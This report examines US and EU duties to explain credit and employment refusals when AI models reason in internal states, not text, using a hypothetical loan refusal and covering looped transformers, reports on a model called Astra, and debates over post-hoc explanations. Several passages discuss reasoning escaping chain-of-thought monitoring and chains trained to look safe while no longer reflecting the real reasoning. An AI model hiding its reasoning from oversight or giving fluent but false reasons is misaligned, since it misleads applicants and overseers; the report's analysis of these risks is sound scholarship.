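# Legal duties to give reasons when AI reasoning no longer appears as text

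## What latent reasoning is and which decisions must be explained

Laws in the United States and the European Union require lenders, employers and some other organisations to tell people why they were refused credit, given a poor score or dismissed. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, so that applicants can correct mistakes, see what to improve and notice discrimination. Newer European rules address automated decisions directly and entitle people to some explanation of how a system reached its result.

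Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, at first seemed to make the duty to give reasons easier to meet, because many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer. A lender that holds this text, called a chain of thought, has at least something to disclose. Some newer designs use latent reasoning, which means they carry out some or all of those steps in internal numbers that never become words. An organisation that relies on latent reasoning and owes someone an explanation has to construct one afterwards, usually called a post-hoc explanation, by a method separate from the one that made the decision. Whether such an explanation is legally adequate is the central question of the subject, and the answer differs from one law to another. Part of the difficulty is that a refusal has causes (whatever produced the model's output) and may also have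 a justification (grounds that make it acceptable under the applicable rules), and an explanation can get the justification right but the causes wrong.

This report returns to one hypothetical case. A person applies for a loan with a debt-to-income ratio of 47%, meaning that debt payments take 47 cents of every dollar earned. The applicant has three years of credit history and four recent credit enquiries, which are entries recorded when lenders check a credit file. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

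### Reasoning in a written chain

A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. The last layer produces a final list, the hidden state, from which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. A single run can do only a limited amount of reasoning, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that limit as the model's depth, or how much it can work out in one step before it has to write something down.

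A chain of thought gets around the limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result, take it back in as input and continue from there, much as a person does long division on paper. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes modern reasoning models as generating an explicit chain before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that made the company confident it could train this ability at scale came in mid-2023.

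*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's text can reveal its reasoning. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and gets back to the earlier ones only when the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text. People can usually read that text because models trained on human writing use words roughly as humans do.

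The argument is weaker for a loan refusal than for the sabotage and cyberattacks that worry Korbak and colleagues. They describe chains as incomplete records, since relevant reasoning can take place outside them, and their argument covers only tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Comparing a ratio, a length of history and a number of enquiries with a lender's criteria is probably not that hard. A capable model could decide the hypothetical application in one pass through its layers. If it wrote a chain anyway, that would reflect what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, a tendency to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it.

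So a lender can encounter unwritten reasoning even in a conventional model, and this becomes more likely as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text more accurately after their first stage of training also reason better without a written chain. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning.

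### Reasoning in internal states

Latent designs remove the need for a model to reason in text, even on hard problems. The two main methods are running some of the model's layers several times before it writes its next token, and feeding its hidden state back in as input in place of the next token.

The name for repeated layers is recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a proof of concept with 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It works in this order:

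1. A "prelude" of two layers turns the input text x into an internal representation, e = P(x).
2. A core block of four layers runs in a loop. It starts from a random state s₀ and computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), so every pass takes in both the previous state and the original input.
3. After the chosen number of passes, a "coda" of two layers converts the last state into probabilities for the next token.

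The model has eight physical layers, but with 32 passes a computation goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, so an operator can raise it later without retraining. Extra passes kept improving results on grade-school mathematics problems after results on an easier question-answering test had levelled off.

Each of those passes produces a list of 5,280 numbers for each position in the text, and no words. Writing a token reduces that state to one choice from a vocabulary of 65,536, which is 16 bits of information. Geiping and colleagues consider that reduction wasteful, and they hope the loop can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial intuition. When they traced the states, they saw the numbers move in orbits on prompts that called for arithmetic. These orbits are real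 features of the computation, but nobody could give them as reasons in a refusal letter.

The second design, continuous thought, keeps the step-by-step form of a chain of thought but replaces the words with the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in an equation with two branches. In text mode, the model draws a token y from probabilities computed from its hidden state h, and the next input is the list of numbers that represents that token: eₜ₊₁ = Emb(yₜ₊₁). In latent mode, the model skips the draw and uses the hidden state itself as the next input: eₜ₊₁ = hₜ.

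*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, an early and widely copied version of latent reasoning. Its training starts with examples of written reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. The training objective rewards only better prediction of what follows, not compression of the replaced text, and the designers did not intend the thoughts to be translated back into language. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, a design that stays closer to text. A CODI model learns to match its hidden states, at particular steps, to those of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. Its states therefore have a written counterpart during training, but not when the model later decides a case.

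Zou and colleagues combine text and latent reasoning in one model. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a marker that opens latent mode. A small adapter, with about 10 million parameters for a model of 4 billion, then reshapes each hidden state to resemble a normal input, so the model can continue without producing words. Latent mode ends when the reshaped state is closer to the closing marker than to any other token. The model then returns to text, which it needs to run a search or code. The same nearest-token lookup can turn every latent step into pseudo-text, so latent reasoning can be read in some designs.

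The unwritten steps affect this system's answers. When Zou and colleagues replaced the latent passages of their 14-billion-parameter model with passages from a different problem, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 88.2% to 48.6%. Their training results also suggest commercial pressure towards latent reasoning. The reward covered correct answers, valid format and tool use but not the choice of mode, yet the model moved more and more of its reasoning into latent mode as training went on. The finished systems cost between 2.7 and 3.7 times less to run than text-based equivalents. The method also converts an existing model, so a developer doesn't have to start from scratch.

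The two designs leave different traces. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that written chains and continuous thoughts both lengthen the sequence a model has to hold, while repeating layers does not. A continuous thought therefore occupies a position in the sequence that an operator could log, even if only as numbers. The intermediate states of a looped pass are lost unless someone decides in advance to save them.

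### How far deployed systems have gone

The models described so far are research models with at most 14 billion parameters. The Information published the best-known report of latent reasoning in a commercial product, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, on 1 September 2026. It wrote that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming model would make the model reveal less of its "thinking". According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, and the technique was recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, wrote that OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of the architecture.

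Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered on social media that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Depth here means the longest chain of calculations that a model must carry out one after another (吕, 2026, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*). Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible, and Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture later.

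If the figure is accurate, Astra still has to write out its reasoning on long problems. Looping took Geiping and colleagues' model from 8 layers to 132, more than sixteen times its physical depth. A factor of two over GPT-4 is modest beside that, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into an absolute depth. The assurance also concerns problems too long for one step, so it is less reassuring about short decisions like the hypothetical loan, which may never have needed a written chain of reasoning.

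Whether the loop accounts for Astra's shorter chains is in dispute. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, written just after the model's release in early September, treats the architecture claims as rumours. A Chinese translation of that article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, summarises Raschka's argument that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write out less reasoning. The summary accepts that Astra's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports that its reasoning has become harder for people to monitor, but finds no evidence linking the decline to looping. Astra's architecture remains unconfirmed, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described it as "reportedly" a looped transformer on 5 December 2026.

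Astra is one of several models that may reason without text. Raschka's survey includes looped models with downloadable weights, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro, which a lender or software vendor could run on its own machines. 吕 reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques. In Europe, developers may have to report such changes to a regulator, but that report would not give a refused applicant an explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the evaluation of written reasoning goes into a filing to the AI Office.

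### Three ways for the text to be missing

An organisation may have no written reasoning to disclose for quite different reasons, and the law may not treat them alike.

Most automated credit decisions never involved words. A traditional scorecard multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Newer scoring models, such as large collections of decision trees, are harder to follow but also turn numbers into a score. If such a model refused the hypothetical applicant, the lender, or the vendor that supplied the score, would have the whole calculation, with no reasoning missing, and the task would be to express it in words. Lenders have faced that task for decades, and much of the law on reasons for credit refusals developed around it.

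A withheld chain of thought raises a problem of access. The model wrote something about the 47% ratio or the four enquiries, but the provider, the company that built the model, kept the text. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make decisions, received only the answer and perhaps a summary. OpenAI withheld the raw chain from users of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed them a model-generated summary instead. Because a record exists, a contract, a regulator or a court might conceivably require the provider to disclose it.

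Forcing developers to disclose a model's chain of thought could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show chains to users and made no recommendation either way. They argue that visible chains would put developers under pressure to train the text to look safe and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and that the text might then stop reflecting how the model arrives at its answers. A legal duty to disclose chains would add to that pressure. An applicant refused credit might then receive a fluent paragraph about debt ratios that had little to do with the refusal.

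When a model reasons without writing anything down, there is no reasoning text to disclose. The model takes in the application, runs its layers once or many times, and produces the refusal as its first text. The provider has no more text than the deployer. Only the input, the output, the model itself and, if someone saved them, the internal states remain. Researchers can run the model again with altered facts or try to decode its states, but any explanation they produce is a reconstruction. A single decision can also combine written and latent reasoning. In the hybrid system of Zou and colleagues, latent steps made up 29% of the total in the 4-billion-parameter model and 37% in the model twice that size, so a complete copy of the text would still omit a good part of the reasoning.

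It is hard to establish how often each case arises in lending and hiring. Scorecards and other statistical models remain the usual tools for consumer credit. Vendors market language models for reading loan documents, drafting credit memos and ranking CVs, but firms seldom publish how much weight they give the output or whether a person reviews it. None of the reporting on Astra connects it with a loan or a job application. Zou and colleagues tested their agents on mathematics, science, medicine and web search. Refusals based on latent reasoning are foreseeable but not yet well documented.

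A language model can affect a decision even when a scorecard makes it. Suppose a model read the hypothetical applicant's payslips and calculated the 47% ratio that the scorecard then used. The lender could fully explain the score and still be unable to say how the model arrived at that ratio.

### The duties in outline

In the credit case, the main US duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with its implementing Regulation B, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the main European duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. All these laws place the duty on the organisation that takes the decision or uses the data, and none of the provisions below places it on a company merely because it built the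 model. If a lender's provider withholds the chain of thought, the lender therefore has to explain something that the provider holds.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Trigger | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The creditor | Adverse action, such as refusing credit or worsening the terms of an existing account | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
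| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Whoever takes adverse action using a consumer report | Adverse action that rests wholly or partly on information in the report | Notice of the action, the agency that supplied the report, the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors, and any credit score used, with the key factors that lowered it |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 (EU) | The controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to process the data | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects; the person receives information when the controller obtains the data, and again on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences for the person |
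| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | The creditor | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, when the consumer asks | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | A decision that uses the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights; the person has to ask | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision |
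| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 (EU) | The digital labour platform | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation of the decision, with written reasons for the most serious ones, such as suspending an account or refusing pay |

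## Four views on whether systems with latent reasoning can meet the duty

None of these laws mentions latent reasoning. The relevant arguments mostly come from an older debate about black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated for a person to follow or that their owners keep secret. A model that reasons in internal numbers is a black box of the first kind, so the arguments apply to it fairly well. They fall into four views, which disagree at least as much about the purpose of an explanation as about the technology.

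### Only the factors matter

The most permissive view is that a lender must disclose which factors counted against the applicant but need not explain how the model processed them. Latent reasoning therefore doesn't change what the lender has to disclose. If the 47% ratio and the four enquiries led to the refusal, the lender must name them, whether the calculation used a scorecard, a written chain or a loop of unwritten states.

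The best support for this view is the official commentary on Regulation B. It does not require a creditor to describe how or why a factor hurt the application, and it lets creditors choose how to select the reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Lenders already work under this rule with scorecards, which have no written reasoning either. Coglianese (2021) takes a similar view of government decisions in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggesting that a highly automated state might readily meet the longstanding principles of US administrative law. Coglianese was writing about machine learning in general, so applying the argument to latent reasoning extends it.

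However, the same commentary requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scorecard can look up which factors the card scored and how many points the applicant lost on each. A language model takes in every word of the application, and the lender can find out which words affected the decision only by studying how the model processed them.

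Farahany (2025), who teaches law at Duke University, makes this objection in *The Glass Box Paradox* with a letter much like the hypothetical one. Farahany offered students three explanations of a credit refusal, and they all preferred the one citing a debt-to-income ratio of 47%, above the limit of 43%. It was the only one that told them what to fix. But a large neural network may have combined thousands of signals, such as where the applicant shops and when the card payments arrive, without comparing the ratio with a limit. In that case, somebody probably made up the debt-to-income explanation afterwards.

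A lender could respond by restricting the model's inputs. If the model receives only the ratio, the length of credit history and the number of enquiries, then shopping habits can't have affected the decision (unless one of the three stands in for them), and the letter can be wrong only about which of the three mattered most. This is an improvement, but it removes much of the reason for using a language model. The lender would also still need a way to rank the three factors, which for a model with latent reasoning will be a post-hoc explanation.

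### A tested reconstruction is enough

Some researchers and lenders are comfortable with that. They hold that a post-hoc explanation is good enough if someone has tested it against the model's behaviour. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure of this kind for writing adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe how it works:

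1. The lender groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, so that several measures of credit history become one factor.
2. It picks a reference profile, a set of values that the model would approve.
3. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each switch moves the score. The average is the factor's Shapley value, a form of feature attribution.
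4. It names the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

The procedure uses only inputs and scores, so it would work as well on a model with latent reasoning as on any other, provided the lender can get a score from the model. An auditor could repeat every step.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations of this type capture most of what a model has learned. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built predictors from explanations and measured how well they performed. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the black box scored 0.917, an interpretable model 0.900, and a predictor built from the explanations of SHAP, a popular attribution tool, 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box paired with explanations stays more accurate than the interpretable model and reveals almost as much. However, this result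 concerns many explanations taken together, and a refused applicant receives only one.

A harder problem is that "tested" has no single meaning. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established tests of an explanation's faithfulness. The first checks how well the attributions predict changes in the score when the inputs change. The second checks whether the named factors alone are enough to support the result, and the third checks whether removing them weakens it. They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender could therefore choose a test that its explanations pass.

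In their credit example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's estimate of an applicant's default risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. A record of missed payments adds 3 points, and recent enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the blame under the Shapley method | Fall in the risk score if this factor alone were put right |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
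| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. If the credit file overstated how much credit the applicant was using, correcting that entry would help more than fixing either named factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The lender's arithmetic is correct and its way of dividing the joint effect is defensible, but that division hides the most useful fact.

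Other critics doubt that any test could rescue the approach. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that explanations of single decisions can be useful in all cases only if the model is already simple. A function's behaviour at one point is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere unless something limits how much it can vary. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a person who appeals by disputing a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself.

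Shanklin and colleagues reply to the first worry, the conflict among tests, by asking what the explanation is for. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the reference profile should be someone who only just qualified. One of the methods suggested in the Regulation B commentary does roughly this. The Wells Fargo procedure also allows it, although the bank's researchers illustrated it with an applicant who qualified by a wider margin. Shanklin and colleagues find no such answer for joint effects. Ranking factors by what each would change on its own also fails in some cases. If either of two bad marks is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one changes nothing, so the method identifies neither as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues would probably agree that a lender has to test its explanations. They don't claim that passing a test makes an explanation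 legally adequate, and their own example is a good reason to doubt it.

### Only interpretable models will do

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, journal version 2019) that lenders, courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and a lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody can be sure which one.

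Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A lender could make the same mistake in its letter by citing the four enquiries when the model had relied on something correlated with them.

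Rudin also rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she finds little difference between complex models and simple ones. In Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and others, gives a theoretical reason. When outcomes are noisy, as loan defaults are, many different models perform about equally well, and some are likely to be simple.

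Rudin's 2018 paper says that the GDPR requires an explanation but not an interpretable model, and that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be accurate. She proposed a new rule that would stop organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker alternative would require them to report how well interpretable models perform the same task.

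Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) later made the claim about existing law in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, where they write that explanations must be "completely faithful" to satisfy legal requirements, meaning that they must reveal the reasoning the model actually used. For the United States, they rely on a 2022 statement by the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that applicants keep their right to a specific explanation when a lender uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. That statement doesn't fully support their conclusion, because a lender can give a specific reason without revealing a whole reasoning process. The bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), although the statutory duty remains.

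Rudin's allies have a stronger legal case when they write about the state. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), law professor Brandon Garrett argues that the US Constitution entitles people to meaningful notice before the government takes their liberty or property, and that a black box "offers no notice". In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Garrett and Rudin proposed a presumption in favour of interpretable systems in criminal justice, with the burden on the government to justify any exception. In France, *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) finds that the Constitutional Council's reading of the law seems to limit the administration's use of deep learning.

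*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) extends the argument to private decisions. Douglas, a bioethicist at Monash University, holds that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models and that European rules should allow fully automated decisions only when they use such models. Unlike Rudin, he accepts that this reduces accuracy somewhat. He would also go further in the hypothetical case, because he opposes automating predictions about what people will do, including whether they will repay a car loan. By contrast, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University philosophy blog, supports banning AI systems from high-stakes decisions only if nobody can explain their output, and it expresses doubt that this is true of complex AI.

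The main legal objection is that most duties to explain require less. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) sorts these duties into four levels of strictness, and only the strictest, which requires an organisation to hand over the whole model, rules out black boxes. None of the credit duties outlined above requires this. A practical objection is that, under Rudin's proposed rule, someone would have to decide whether two models perform equally well. In the 2026 comparison, for example, the interpretable model scored 0.017 below the black box. Interpretable models can also become unreadable. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on financial decisions, warns that rule lists, decision trees and similar models get harder to follow as they grow.

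In reply to the last point, Rudin fairly argues that a large model can still give a short explanation of each decision. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* also allows exceptions, including for tasks where building an interpretable model is impractical. Comparing three numbers with a lender's criteria is plainly not such a task, but reading a bundle of payslips might be. A lender could therefore accept Rudin's argument for the decision and still use a language model to prepare the figures.

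But an interpretable model doesn't guarantee a lawful letter. Zhong and colleagues wanted lenders to be able to explain decisions without helping competitors copy the model. Under their definition, an explanation is faithful if it includes every condition in one rule that the model applied, and the lender may add other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the model's rule is "income below 5,000", then "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" counts as faithful. They argue that the lender could have split its rule by age and ended up with an equivalent model. However, a US lender that sent this explanation would cite age, which its model never scored, and the Regulation B commentary limits the reasons to factors actually scored.

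### People are owed a justification

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026), of the University of Warsaw, argues that finding out what happened inside the model answers the wrong question. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a result, and the context of justification, which is the case they make for it. Judges arrive at decisions partly through intuition and bias, but people expect a judgment that connects the facts to the law, not a record of the judge's neural activity. Górski objects that explanation tools often give consumers a description of the model's internal processes instead of a justification.

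On this view, a lender that sends a refused borrower a list of weights has produced a "regulatory fiction", because it has complied with a transparency rule on paper but given the borrower nothing they can use. Górski draws partly on earlier studies in which he and colleagues showed lawyers the output of such tools. The lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that the software had highlighted as important. Those studies concerned legal work rather than loans, but borrowers seem unlikely to do better.

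Górski wants the explanation to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that leads from one to the other. Suppose the hypothetical lender has a written limit of 43%. Its letter would state the limit, explain why the lender has one, show how the lender calculated the 47% from the applicant's income and debts, and invite the applicant to correct the figures. None of that comes from the model's internal states, so latent reasoning presents no special difficulty. The lender also can't cite the model in place of its own reasons. Górski compares the lender to a Polish court that relies on an expert witness and still has to give reasons of its own.

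Górski argues for a broad right to both a technical explanation and a legal justification, and he thinks that EU law already supports this reading. He suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) reaches a compatible position from political philosophy. It holds that those who exercise governing power must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen, and that this doesn't require a detailed account of how a complex model operates.

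A sound justification can still conceal the real reason for a decision. Suppose the model marked the applicant down because of a pattern in the application that stands in for ethnicity. The 47% ratio also breaches the lender's limit, so the lender can write an accurate letter about the ratio and never discover the discrimination. US law requires notices partly to prevent such discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history suggesting that creditors are less likely to discriminate if they have to state the basis of their decisions, but this works only if they state the real basis.

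Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise a more general worry in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four functions of reason-giving in law: it improves decisions, helps people challenge them, respects the people on both sides as agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine-generated explanations serve the first three functions badly and the fourth very well. A language model that drafts persuasive refusals would make the lender look legitimate whether or not the refusals were fair.

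Defenders of justification can answer that there are other ways to catch discrimination. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* suggests counterfactual comparisons, which hold the morally relevant features of two people constant and vary one that should be irrelevant, such as race. A lender could run these comparisons on a model whose reasoning nobody can read, but they would test the model's behaviour, so the justification would be only as trustworthy as the tests.

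### Whether reasons need a decider with motives

The analogy with judges raises the question of whether a machine can have reasons in the sense that law requires. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, considerations that favour a decision and that the decider actually took into account. They reject the common defence of opaque AI that human brains are inscrutable too, because brain chemistry never justified an official decision. We can ask people what moved them and scrutinise the decision in the light of their answer, so they are not black boxes in the sense that matters. Giving reasons is part of respecting a person's agency, and a public body that relies on a prediction nobody can verify shows less of that respect.

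Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, deny that justification depends on motive. An official's motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. When officials explain a decision, they reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out their own. Slosser and Olsen would require only that an AI system supply reasons as good as the ones people write, and they suggest checking this with something like a Turing test, which compares a machine's output with a human's. Such a test would measure how convincing the reasons are, but not whether they had anything to do with the decision. This is odd, because Slosser and Olsen also want institutions to guard against explanations that are persuasive but false.

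Slosser and Olsen also overstate their opponents' position. They cite Sarid and Ben-Zvi's article among arguments against using black-box AI for legal decisions at all. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi say that they are not making a general case against machine learning, and that efficiency can outweigh the loss of reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that having to give reasons improves decisions because people take more care when they know they must explain themselves. A model is under no such pressure, but the lender's staff are when they choose a model and decide what information it may use, so the duty can still improve those choices.

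The debate about motives matters less for credit than it first appears. Lenders have long given reasons for refusals by scorecard, and a scorecard has no motives. The Regulation B commentary still requires those reasons to identify accurately the scored factors that caused the refusal. An American lender can therefore comply even if its decision system has no motives, but not by giving a justification unrelated to why the applicant was refused. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument has more force against public bodies, which are its target.

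### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to four questions, and someone can side with Rudin on one and with Górski on another.

1. What does the law require the lender to explain? It could be the factors that counted, the model's reasoning or the grounds for the refusal. This depends on the wording of each law, and a lender that satisfies one law may fail another.
2. May the lender compose its reasons after the decision? Górski treats this as normal, as it is for judges. Those who rely on tested reconstructions allow it on conditions. Rudin would avoid the need for it, because an interpretable model produces its reasons along with its result.
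3. Are reconstructions accurate? If they are not, a lender that has to name the real factors can't safely use a model with latent reasoning. Górski's position depends on accuracy less, except where the justification is also supposed to expose discrimination.
4. Can the recipient use what the lender sends? An accurate attribution can fail here, as it does for the applicant who never learns to check the misreported credit entry. An invented reason can seem to pass. An applicant who reads that 47% is above the limit knows exactly what to do, and may pay off the debt, apply again and receive another refusal.

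## Credit in the United States: what counts as a specific reason

US credit law comes close to the view that only the factors matter, but a lender still has to establish which factors those were.

### What a refusal letter must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details of the duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses without stating its reasons but offers to give them, the applicant has 60 days to ask.

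Some answers are too vague to count as specific reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that represents low-income consumers, pointed out to members of Congress. Presumably, a lender can't just tell applicants that an AI system declined their application either.

The official commentary on Regulation B sets the level of detail. Besides requiring reasons to describe accurately the factors considered or scored, it includes these rules:

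- Because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- The lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

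A lender could therefore refuse the hypothetical applicant with a letter that lists only "debt-to-income ratio" and "recent credit enquiries". It wouldn't have to mention the 47% figure, its own limit, or why enquiries worry lenders.

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, the applicant's legal rights stay the same, but the lender loses some of its evidence about which factors mattered.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. The notes to the forms forbid a lender from ticking the closest reason if it isn't the one the lender used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references". In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a car lender that had told an applicant only that his credit references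 were insufficient. The court considered this misleading or, at best, too vague.

The commentary carries more weight than most regulatory guidance. ECOA protects lenders from liability if they followed an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid. Lenders therefore have a strong incentive to use the methods the commentary describes.

### Two accepted methods, two different letters

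When a lender refuses an applicant based on a scorecard, it has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary accepts various methods and describes two, both from 1982. In each, the lender compares the applicant's points on every factor with an average and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average is taken either over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants.

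The hypothetical lender's scorecard has a pass mark of 110. The applicant gets 20 points for the debt ratio, 35 for length of credit history and 25 for enquiries, which makes 80.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Credit history | 35 | 38 | 3 | 50 | 15 |
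| Enquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 | 32 | 7 |

The debt ratio ranks first in both comparisons. If the letter lists two reasons, the second is enquiries when the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and credit history when it compares the applicant with all applicants. The second reason differs because this applicant's short credit history is unusual among all applicants, but hardly separates the applicant from people who barely passed, who tend to have short histories too.

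The reason given affects what the applicant does next. Someone told about enquiries might stop applying for other loans for a while, and someone told about credit history might check whether the file is missing an old account. With three factors, the lender could list them all, but a real scorecard may have a dozen. Neither letter tells the applicant how to qualify. Raising the debt-ratio score to 45, the average for people who barely passed, would bring the total only to 105.

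The regulator accepts both letters, so more than one set of reasons can be legally accurate. With either method, the lender reconstructs the reasons after the scorecard has produced its total, using averages that played no part in the scoring. An explanation is therefore not inadequate under Regulation B merely because it is post-hoc.

But in these reconstructions the points for each factor are known, so the two letters differ only because of the choice of average. A lender using a language model would first have to estimate each factor's contribution, and also deal with the joint effects that troubled Shanklin and colleagues.

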